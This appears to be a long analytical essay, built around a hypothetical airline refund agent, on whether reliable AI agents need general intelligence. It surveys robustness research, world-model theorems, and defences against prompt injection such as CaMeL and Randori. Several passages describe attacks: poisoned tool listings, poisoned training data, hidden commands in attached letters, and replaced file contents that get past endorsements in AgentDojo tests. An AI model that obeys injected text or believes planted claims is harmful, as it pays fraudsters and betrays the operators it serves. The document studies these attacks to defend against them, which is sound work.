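Anyone who lists changes may leave one out. Researchers in image recognition deal with this by setting a limit and requiring the system to cope with everything inside it. They had found that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, could make a classifier misread it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the requirement as a formula:

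adversarial loss = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. S is the set of allowed changes, such as all those that alter each pixel by at most a small amount. For each image, the formula takes the allowed change δ that raises the loss most, then averages the resulting losses over the images. Training looks for the model with the lowest average. If the loss is close to zero, no allowed change fools the classifier, but changes outside S still might.

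Measuring accuracy in the worst case instead of on average can greatly change the result. Suppose each message to the refund agent has 100 allowed rewordings and the agent mishandles exactly one of them. Its accuracy is 99 per cent when averaged over the rewordings, as in the Princeton robustness ratio, but zero when each message is scored on its worst rewording.

However, testers have to find the worst change, and they may miss it. Mądry and colleagues searched by repeatedly nudging each image in the direction that raised the loss. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their classifiers correctly identified 89 per cent of handwritten digits and 46 per cent of small photographs. They acknowledged that more damaging changes could exist within the bound. Certified robustness removes that doubt with a proof that no change in S can succeed. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a standard on neural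 networks, similarly distinguishes between demonstrating robustness with statistics and proving it. A draft of the next part describes formal methods as a way to demonstrate robustness under "locally varying conditions".

"Local" is hard to define for an agent. A picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat if no pixel changes by more than a shade, but text has no distance within which every change preserves the meaning. Changing "you cancelled my flight" to "I cancelled my flight" alters one word and can reverse the right outcome, while translating the whole message into Portuguese should make no difference. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) make the same point about the tool descriptions an agent chooses from, which have "no natural perturbation radius".

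Sequences of actions make this harder still. A classifier receives one image and gives one answer, but the refund agent's second input depends on its first action. A small change in the opening message might lead it to look up a different booking, which could change everything it reads afterwards. The size of a change in its actions is also a poor guide to harm, because a payment of $4,000 differs from one of $400 by one character.

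Some researchers have put the bound on the training data instead of the message. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies an agent's choice of tool against poisoned training examples, which an attacker plants to make the agent call the wrong one. The method divides 50,000 examples into 500 groups, so each poisoned example can directly affect only one group. In the median test case, the attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to overcome the guarantee. But the agent chose the right tool only 67 per cent of the time, and the guarantee doesn't cover false messages from passengers, so the airline would still need other protection at the refund desk.

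### Changes an attacker chooses

Mądry and colleagues consider an attacker who can change an input only by a perturbation from a fixed set, S. But a fraudster who writes to an airline can send any text, see what happens, and try again.

Official documents tend to treat deliberate attacks separately from robustness. A paragraph on cybersecurity in Article 15 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including inputs designed to make a model fail. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discusses adversarial use under security and resilience, though it describes resilience as related to robustness.

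This division suits an organisation with separate teams for bugs and break-ins, but it is hard to apply to an agent. A confused passenger and a fraudster may both write that the airline cancelled a flight that left on time. The agent receives the same text from both, although the passenger has made an error and the fraudster may be mounting an attack. It also isn't clear that a fraudster with a real ticket is an unauthorised third party.

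Some changes fall between accident and attack. Freiesleben and Grote describe people who adapt to a model that judges them, for example by making small financial transactions to raise their credit scores. Similarly, passengers might share a phrase that seems to get refunds approved, and the agent would then receive many more requests of a kind that its tests barely covered.

Yeon and colleagues measure how robust an agent is to changes that respond to its choices. In their main test, the agent has a pool of 300 tools. Search software shortlists ten, and a language model picks one. In each round, another language model imitates outside publishers by adding five tools to the pool, with plausible descriptions and labels such as "v2" or "[official]". The added tools don't work, and each new batch depends on which tool the agent picked last. The agent passes a trial only if it chooses a suitable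 tool in all ten rounds.

The researchers use 1,000 trials to calculate an upper bound on the agent's true success rate, with 95 per cent confidence. On the two hardest tests the bound was about 20 per cent, which corresponds to roughly 180 successful trials. If the rounds were independent, the agent would have about an 84 per cent chance of choosing correctly in each one. The study used small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how the best agents of 2026 would do.

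An upper bound also can't show that an agent is good enough, only that it isn't. It applies only to the publishers that the test imitated, and a cleverer publisher could do more damage. The airline could avoid this problem by giving its agent only the airline's own tools, but it can't choose its passengers.

### Changes left open

NIST's framework defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", a phrase from the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723. NIST adds that the circumstances include uses "not initially anticipated". The definition in the standard ISO/IEC 25059, as quoted by the software-quality site arc42, is stricter and requires functional correctness "under any circumstances".

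No agent could fully meet that requirement. If the airline's database wrongly listed every flight as cancelled and there was no other source to check, neither the agent nor a clerk, however intelligent, could tell which refunds were due. Freiesleben and Grote write that universal domains "generally make little sense", because every model's performance drops under some conditions.

NIST's definition is more practical because it also requires a system to minimise potential harm in an unexpected setting. For example, if a passenger writes from a hospital about a ticket her daughter bought, an agent that passes her claim to a clerk has limited the harm, but the clerk still has to handle the claim.

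Another approach is to wait for conditions to change and measure the effect. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, which come from unmodified images, from synthetic ones, in which researchers alter existing images. In an example from *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026), a classifier that has learned that grass predicts a cow may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. For the refund agent, a natural shift might come when the airline buys a smaller rival and inherits its tickets.

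A model that was more accurate before a shift will usually be more accurate after it too, without being any more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f before and after the shift. β(acc₁) is the post-shift accuracy expected of an ordinary model that starts at acc₁. The researchers estimate β by fitting a line to the rescaled results of many models. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

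Suppose refund agents that were 60 per cent accurate before the merger typically fall to 45 per cent after it, and those that were 80 per cent accurate typically fall to 68. Agent A falls from 80 to 68 per cent, and agent B falls from 60 to 50. A is slightly more robust by the Princeton ratio, at 0.85 to B's 0.83. B has higher effective robustness, because its accuracy after the merger is five points above what is typical for agents that started at 60 per cent, while A's is exactly what is typical for those that started at 80. The airline should still choose A, because it settles more claims correctly both before and after the merger.

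To guard against this mistake, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a technique produces. Classifiers trained to resist Mądry's kind of attack had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points to small changes between video frames. But this kind of training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points in one common type of model.

The study compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Robustness to synthetic changes often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural changes, and some models trained on 100 times the usual amount of data gained no robustness. These results are old and do not involve agents, but they give an airline reason not to assume that an agent tested only with typos and timeouts will cope with a merger.

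Effective robustness is also harder to measure for agents. Taori and colleagues used natural test sets whose labels people had carefully checked, and people do about as well on the best-known one as on the original test set. But refund requests after a merger might be harder for everyone, including people. The airline would also need results from many agents to estimate β, and it couldn't calculate the score until it had requests from after the merger. The same calculation, with a measure of general capability in place of acc₁, could help test the general-intelligence view.

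In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses "robustness" in a much more modest sense. He ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle.

| Degree of generalisation | What the system handles | Chollet's example | At the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cases with no uncertainty | Playing tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility | Looking up a fixed fee |
| Local, or "robustness" | New cases from a known distribution, within well-defined tasks | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs | A new message about an ordinary cancelled flight |
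| Broad, or "flexibility" | Unforeseen situations across a broad category of related tasks | Making coffee in a random kitchen | The claim from the hospital |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks across many domains | Human beings | Moving from refunds to negotiating fuel contracts |

Chollet treats robustness as the lowest degree of generalisation and describes it as adaptation to "known unknowns". An agent that handles new messages about ordinary cancellations could be robust by his definition and still fail NIST's, which includes uses that nobody anticipated. Chollet would use the term "flexibility" for the ability to handle those uses.

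*Robustness and Generalization* (2010) proves that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", which roughly means that its average loss on new examples is close to that on the training examples. The theorem doesn't cover a change in conditions between training and use. Freiesleben and Grote think that a model must generalise in this sense to be robust, but that generalising is not enough.

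Chollet also distinguishes between what is new to a system and what is new to its developers. Under what he calls developer-aware generalisation, a situation counts as new only if neither the system nor its developers have met it before. If the airline's engineers read about the hospital claim and write a rule for it, the agent may handle the next one correctly, but the engineers did the generalising. An agent can therefore seem flexible because its developers keep adding rules.

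### Where the two views disagree

Supporters of the general-intelligence and narrow-robustness views can largely agree about listed and bounded changes, such as a timeout or a fixed set of rewordings. A test can show whether an agent copes with these, and passing doesn't obviously require general intelligence. The two sides disagree mainly about changes that an attacker chooses or that nobody has specified, because no test can cover all of them.

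One response from the narrow-robustness side is to change the goal to limiting the probability of an unsafe outcome, such as an irreversible payment, before a task ends. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes doing this with a filter around the agent. The limit is meant to hold for any model that respects the filter, so the airline could replace the model without repeating the certification.

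A simple spending limit works similarly. If the harness blocks every payment above $500, no message can cause a larger payment, as long as the block works. Freiesleben and Grote call robustness trivial when the modifier has no causal effect on the target. Triviality is an advantage here because the limit covers every possible message, including hostile and unforeseen ones. But a thief could still collect $499 several times, and the limit doesn't help the agent decide the hospital claim.

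Supporters of the general-intelligence view can reply that open-ended delegation means getting such claims right. That is a fair objection to a spending limit, but it does not show that the agent needs general intelligence. Chollet uses that term only for extreme generalisation, while handling whatever passengers might call a refund requires flexibility within one line of work. Supporters would still have to show that an agent cannot have this flexibility without being able to take on entirely new kinds of task. Chollet's examples suggest that an agent could have one without the other. He places a fully self-driving car at the level of flexibility, below general intelligence, though in 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had yet reached even that level.

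## Situations nobody listed in advance

The main argument for the general-intelligence view starts from claims like the one from the hospital, with its voucher, its second surname and its bankrupt travel agency. The argument has three premises:

1. Open-ended work keeps producing situations that no designer listed.
2. Handling them takes knowledge and inference from outside the task, here about families, surnames and insolvency.
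3. The ability to supply these for arbitrary situations is general intelligence.

If all three are true, an agent without general intelligence will eventually get a claim it can't handle, and the airline won't know in advance which one.

### Brittle expert systems

The argument is older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) described these programs as brittle, meaning that they break down on problems their builders did not foresee. An expert system for refunds might have one rule for cancelled flights and another for vouchers. If a customer submitted a voucher from a bankrupt agency, the system would either apply the voucher rule anyway or find no rule, because it contains nothing about bankruptcy.

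Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) developed this into a general account in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Their Knowledge Principle holds that a program must know a great deal about the world it operates in to perform a complex task well. Their Breadth Hypothesis adds that, to handle unexpected situations, it must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. A clerk who has never seen a voucher from a bankrupt agency can fall back on the general idea that whoever holds the money owes the refund, and can compare the voucher with a gift card from a shop that has closed.

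Lenat was already testing the idea with Cyc, a project he had started in 1984 to write down common sense by hand as millions of facts and rules. According to a history of the project on neonvagabond.xyz, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but did not produce the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted. Its known commercial uses involve standard expert-system methods. This is evidence against writing common sense down by hand, but broad knowledge could still be useful to a program that acquires it another way. Language models have since acquired a great deal of it from text.

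### The argument applied to language models

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the brittleness remains. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview. In his example, reported by Calcalist, a coding model alternates between two bugs. When the user points out the second, the model agrees and brings back the first. Sutskever partly blames reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and, he says, makes it "a little too single-minded". He also blames companies for designing that training around tests. He compares the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and is good at little else.

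*Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI* (Wegner, 2026) quotes Patel saying in the same interview that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply, and Sutskever agreeing that this was very confusing. Sutskever did not expect scale alone to solve the problem. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

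In a passage that Patel posted and Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, Sutskever says that "a human being is not an AGI", because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. A new clerk at the refund desk might get the first hospital claim wrong, hear why from a supervisor, and get the next one right. The refund agent, which keeps no memory between conversations, would repeat the mistake until an engineer changed its harness.

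Gary Marcus (2025) argued that nobody can build agents without "common sense, sound reasoning, a tight grounding in reality", and enough theory of mind to infer what a user intends. He also requires systems that reliably do what people ask, which is circular as an explanation of reliability. He expects agents to do a large share of human knowledge work eventually, but probably not this decade, "except in narrow use cases". By making that exception, he concedes much of what supporters of the narrow-robustness view claim.

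These statements predate the strongest models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles suggest that models can cope with at least some unfamiliar rules. But Sutskever was comparing models with people, and closed puzzles cover only part of that comparison.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) express the argument mathematically in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Suppose a ferry company has an agent that reads a barometer each morning and decides whether the ferry sails. Storms come on 30 per cent of days. The barometer reads low on 90 per cent of stormy days and 10 per cent of calm ones, so a low reading means a 79 per cent chance of a storm. Sailing in calm weather earns 1 point, sailing in a storm loses 1, and staying in port earns nothing. The ferry should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below half, so it should stay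 in port when the barometer reads low.

Someone then jams the barometer's needle at low, and the company tells the agent. The reading now carries no information, so the chance of a storm is 30 per cent again, and sailing earns an average of 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3). An agent that still trusts the barometer stays in port and earns nothing. Its regret, the difference between the best possible average and its own, is 0.4.

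The right decision depends on whether low readings cause storms. If they somehow did, jamming the needle would raise the chance of a storm to 79 per cent, and the ferry should stay in port. You can't tell from daily records of readings and storms, however many years they cover, because causation in either direction could produce the same records.

In the theorem, the agent makes one decision to maximise its average utility, the score for how things turn out. The shifts it must cope with are local interventions. Each one sets a variable to a fixed value, or changes its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as swapping low and high. The full set, Σ, contains all local interventions on every variable and all lotteries between them. The agent satisfies a regret bound δ if

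best average utility − agent's average utility ≤ δ, for every shift σ in Σ

Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knows the utility function and such an agent's decisions under every shift can work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. If the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the model is exact. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

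The proof looks for the lottery at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that with probability q someone only jams the needle at low, and with probability 1 − q they jam it and also make a storm certain. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. If p is the chance of a storm when someone only jams the needle, sailing earns an average of

q(1 − 2p) − (1 − q)

which is zero when q = 1/(2(1 − p)). An observer who sees a good agent switch from staying to sailing at q = 5/7 can work out that p is 0.3. If the answer is also 0.3 when the needle is jammed at high, the needle has no effect on storms. Other lotteries, which force the weather and leave the barometer alone, reveal how often it reads low in a storm and in a calm. The observer can conclude that the weather moves the needle. Richens and Everitt recovered causal models in this way from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments,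 each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

Some of the theorem's assumptions barely weaken the argument. The theorem fails for certain finely balanced environments, but the chance of drawing one at random is zero. It also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. An agent that could cope without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one.

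The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment. This holds for a ferry, which does not affect the weather, but not for a refund agent, whose payments change the accounts it reads next. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended it to sequences of decisions.

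The number of shifts the agent must handle matters more. If the ferry company is worried only about jammed needles, it can give its agent one instruction: if we report tampering, ignore the barometer and sail. The agent then needs no model of the weather, though it will do badly in a season when storms come on 60 per cent of days. Engineers who pursue narrow robustness can add another instruction for that season. The theorem applies in full only to an agent that copes with every shift, including those nobody at the company has thought of.

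The theorem still doesn't cover some surprises. Its local interventions change variables already in the environment, and Richens and Everitt note that adding new variables is not naturally a shift of this kind. An agency's bankruptcy may be such an addition if the description of refunds didn't allow for it. The general-intelligence argument relies heavily on cases like this, so the theorem supports it less than the words "robust agents" suggest.

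### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to achieve many goals in one unchanging environment. Their goals are sequences of steps, such as finding a booking, checking the passenger's identity and then paying, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible one. Its choices then reveal the chance P that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result, with an error of at most

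√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches. Suppose the refund agent can look up bookings in a partner airline's system, which sometimes rejects the request. An observer offers it two ways to succeed. It can start with action A and have at most k of the next n lookups rejected, or start with action B and have more than k rejected. A competent agent picks the action that goes with the more likely outcome. The value of k at which it switches from B to A shows roughly how often it must expect a rejection.

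With a depth of 50 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if the partner's system rejects half of all lookups. If the system rejects 1 per cent of them, the error is at most 0.02, twice the true probability of a rejection. The theorem is therefore consistent with an agent that acts as though rejections never happen. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare events, which designers are most likely to leave off a list. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

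They tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and lengthened the records to make the agents more competent. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error in the recovered world model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth. Even the best-trained agents still failed completely at some goals, so an agent can contain a fairly accurate model of its world and be unreliable.

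The original theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole environment and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller family of goals is enough for the theorem to hold.

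Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the demand for competence at every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent without memory of earlier steps will have a failure rate arbitrarily close to 100% on some sufficiently deep goals. They add that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of things that don't matter to the task. In web tasks, success may depend on a single step, such as logging in or choosing the right version of an item.

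Their alternative is to certify one step at a time. With a depth of 50, a δ of 0.1 and a true probability of one half, the error for a step that passes is at most 0.04, compared with 0.11 under the original theorem. But the procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. An airline can measure how often lookups fail, so it could certify its agent's handling of them this way, but it couldn't do so for an event that nobody has thought to measure.

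### Whether the job can be closed

The premise that work keeps producing unlisted situations holds only for some jobs. An airline can put its refund agent behind a web form that accepts only the airline's own tickets for flights it cancelled, and send other claims, such as the hospital one, to a clerk. The certification result helps this approach, because the agent needs to be right only about the steps its job involves.

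How much this helps depends on how many claims don't fit the form. If 50 of every 1,000 don't fit, the airline has delegated most of the work, but if 500 don't, it has delegated only the easier half. Some unusual claims will also look ordinary. A passenger might fill in the form for a ticket that a court has frozen in a divorce, and the agent would have to notice the problem. The Princeton results offer limited reassurance that it would, because GPT-5.5's confidence only partly separated its successes from its failures on airline tasks.

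Limiting a job to situations listed in advance doesn't refute the view that reliable agents need general intelligence, because that view is about open-ended work. But the view matters less to a company that can divide its work into such limited jobs at low cost.

### Whether agents lack the knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum were probably right that unexpected situations require knowledge from outside the task. But a language model is trained on text about bankruptcies, vouchers and married names before it handles its first refund claim. In the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 came close to full marks for general knowledge but scored zero for storing new memories.

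This moves the difficulty from having knowledge to using it at the right moment, and to learning facts that were never in the training text, such as what an airline and an agency agreed before a bankruptcy. Richens and colleagues argue that when nobody can feasibly learn an accurate model in advance, an agent will need to do some of its learning on the job. The speed at which it can interact with the world then limits how fast it learns.

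Reading also has limits as a source of causal knowledge. A model trained only on the ferry company's daily records could not learn whether the barometer's needle affects the weather. A model that has also read an explanation of barometers might answer correctly but still not act on the answer. Richens and Everitt note that large models do well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers dispute whether they are reasoning causally.

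Yamin and colleagues show why memory matters when nobody tells the agent what has changed. Suppose the ferry company doesn't know whether the needle is jammed. A low reading looks the same either way, but the ferry should sail in one case and stay in port in the other. The researchers prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both cases must remember something different in each by the time it decides, such as a week of low readings in bright sunshine. An agent whose experience until then has been identical in both cases can't do well in both, however intelligent it is.

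An engineer can supply some of that memory through the harness. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests. This fits the theorem, although the test was not designed to examine it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a more formal method, in which the agent jointly estimates the current state and which environment it is in. The ferry agent could track the probability of a jammed needle and update it after each sunny day. This requires a model in which needles can jam, so the method handles uncertainty about which known change has occurred better than it handles a change missing from the model.

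### Whether a world model amounts to general intelligence

The theorems do not establish the last premise, because they show only that robust or versatile agents must contain a model of one domain. The agents in the 20-state experiment contained such a model, and nobody would call them generally intelligent. The term "world model" is also broad. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one.

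"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices encode the model, but they say this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain the model in this sense.

A narrow program can learn more than a table. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in Othello, and which developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, even to show positions unlike those in its training, the model's predictions changed to match. Such a program may cope with positions that nobody listed while knowing nothing about the world beyond the board.

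Supporters of the general-intelligence view can reply that a refund desk is much less separate from the rest of the world than an Othello board. Refund claims involve illness, divorce, bankruptcy and fraud, so a good model of refunds would have to include much of ordinary life. This is the strongest point in their favour, but it supports requiring only broad knowledge and some flexibility. The premise is about arbitrary situations, which include requests a refund desk doesn't receive, such as help designing a bridge.

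A wide range of skills may not be the right requirement. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. An AGI that qualified by the number of tasks it had mastered might also fail on a new kind of claim.

Sutskever's remark that a human being is not an AGI is a further problem for the claim that reliable agents require AGI. People handle unusual refund claims every day, so if he is right, the work can't require AGI in his sense. It may instead require the ability to learn from a few cases and apply the lesson to the next one. That is a more plausible requirement than general intelligence, and an agent could in principle meet it within a single line of work.

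## False and hostile input

Some people who write to an airline are lying. An AI agent that handles refunds might know all about vouchers, surnames and bankruptcy and still pay them, because general knowledge rarely settles whether a particular message is true. Willison argues that agents depend on AGI because of this kind of gullibility.

### Willison's argument and its revision

Willison (2023), in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, argues that a language model is useful because it accepts what it is told. If an airline's instructions give new fare rules, its agent has to apply them even if they contradict the model's training data. But an agent also reads text from people with interests of their own, and it shouldn't accept all of that. Willison compares it to a personal assistant who believes everything anyone tells them. He thought this was why he saw so few agents in real use,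 and he was "beginning to suspect" that nobody could fully solve the problem without AGI.

A year later, Willison had seen little progress. He cited a new example in which Google Search had described *Encanto 2*, a film that doesn't exist, by summarising an invented listing on a fan fiction wiki. He asked how good a travel agent or research tool could be if it couldn't distinguish truth from fiction.

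Neither essay explains why the solution would require general intelligence. The unstated argument is probably that to decide whom to believe, an agent must work out who is speaking, what they want and whether their story fits everything else the agent knows, and the story could be about anything. The argument about unlisted situations is similar, but here someone may be choosing the situation to make the agent fail.

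In *2025*, written at the end of the following year, Willison (2025) called his prediction "half right". The magic assistant that does anything you ask had not appeared, but he had been wrong to expect that gullibility would prevent agents from doing useful work through several steps of tool calls. He found such agents extraordinarily useful for programming and search.

Willison's 2023 essay gives part of the explanation. If a model invents a function that doesn't exist, the program fails when someone runs it, and the model can read the error and try again. A coding agent can therefore be wrong about the code and still finish the job, because running the code exposes the mistake. By late 2025 he found coding agents remarkably effective when they had an existing set of tests. A refund desk has no such test for a passenger's account of what a travel agency told her.

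Willison remained worried about security. In a December 2025 post collected in his *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”*, he described his first success with an agent that operates a web browser and said he watched the agent "like a hawk". He also admitted to running coding agents without approving each action. He cited the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who compares this habit to NASA's growing tolerance of a known fault before the Challenger disaster. Willison predicted a similar disaster for coding agents in 2026. In August 2026 he wrote that he would like to be proved wrong and was looking for productive ways to run agents without giving them data or tools that could do harm.

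Willison now thinks agents became useful without AGI, but he still doesn't trust them where an attack could do irreversible damage.

### Obeying text and believing it

"Gullibility" covers two different failures. Suppose a passenger attaches a letter from her travel agency. If the letter contains a command meant for AI systems and the refund agent carries it out, the agent has obeyed someone with no authority over it. This is prompt injection, a term Willison coined in 2022. If the letter contains no command but falsely states that the agency never paid her back, and the agent believes the letter, it has followed the airline's instructions correctly but from a false premise. The *Encanto 2* summary was the second kind of failure, and it happened without an attack on Google.

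Injection and gullibility call for different remedies, although Willison treats injection as a consequence of gullibility. To resist injection, an agent mainly needs information about each passage's source and how much authority that source has. The harness already has much of this information because it fetched the text. Huttmann, the software developer who wrote *The frontier for economic value from AI agents is non-gullibility*, is limited less by what agents can do than by how far he can trust them. He argues that harnesses have no precise way to indicate to a model which parts of its input to trust. He proposes putting a pair of special markers around each passage of lower authority. The markers could be nested, and outside text could never contain them.

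Markers might not be enough to separate privileged text from untrusted text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell studied how models tell the two apart and, according to Willison in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, found that models give more weight to a passage's style than to the labels around it.

Knowing where a claim came from helps less in judging whether it is true, because a fan wiki can be right about a film and even an airline's own database can be wrong about a flight.

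The two problems also overlap. Huttmann points out that a coding agent must follow legitimate instructions in the documentation it reads while rejecting malicious ones. A refund agent might have to follow a partner airline's note on how to reclaim a fare. A rule against obeying any instructions in outside text would stop many attacks, but it would also prevent the agent from doing some of its work.

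### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the CaMeL design in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

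Suppose a supervisor at the airline asks the agent to read a passenger's message and refund her fare if the airline cancelled the flight. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model reads the supervisor's request and the list of tools, but not the message. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the message, extracts a booking reference, looks up the booking, checks the flight's status and pays the fare to the card on the booking.
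2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the booking reference, the interpreter gives the message to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case the reference.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program computes from the value inherits the tags.
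5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the engineers checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. One policy might refuse any payment to an account number that came from a message.

If the message contains a hidden command to pay someone else, the planning model never receives it. The command may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return the wrong reference. The protection comes from how the system is designed, so it doesn't require a model that can recognise an attack.

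CaMeL checks each call against its policies only when the call comes up. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before it runs. Their software converts the program into a map of the possible orders of its steps, then uses a standard verification tool to look for any path that breaks a rule. The airline could require that an identity check always comes before a payment, or that untrusted text never determines the amount. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and rewrites the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

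### The guarantee and its cost

If everything works as intended, an attacker who controls the message cannot add a tool call to the program, and can alter the inputs to a call only as far as the policies allow. This guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports gaps in the tracking. For example, a step that the program skips can reveal something about a secret, and CaMeL doesn't record that.

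Garby and colleagues built an alternative called Randori on a small programming language with machine-checked proofs. The proofs show that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results unless the program explicitly endorses it. The planning model may write these endorsements, but only before it has received any untrusted data.

The comparison of the two systems used the banking section of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The section has 16 tasks and 9 attacks on each, and the comparison included three runs of every combination. Some of the CaMeL runs did not finish, so the last column counts only completed ones.

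| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsements | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

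With only 16 tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more, so the small differences could be due to chance. But CaMeL's policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks with both models.

Separating the two models stopped most attacks. Even with its policies off, CaMeL stopped all but five of 622. Garby and colleagues explain that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack require an action that the program for that task would never contain. The policies stopped the remaining five attacks, but with them on, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the system might do much better.

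Two of the five successes show how the separation can fail. The task was to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file. This let whoever had written the file choose the actions again.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems right for tasks that fail because the planning model wrote a poor program. But some tasks require exactly what the policies forbid, such as paying a bill according to the contents of an untrusted file, and a better planner can't change that. Garby and colleagues report that another system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 tasks on a different part of AgentDojo without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers wrote that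 many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

### Why false claims still get through

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program had endorsed the file in advance, so Randori made the payment without departing from the program. Without endorsements, Randori blocks this attack but also can't do the task when the file is genuine.

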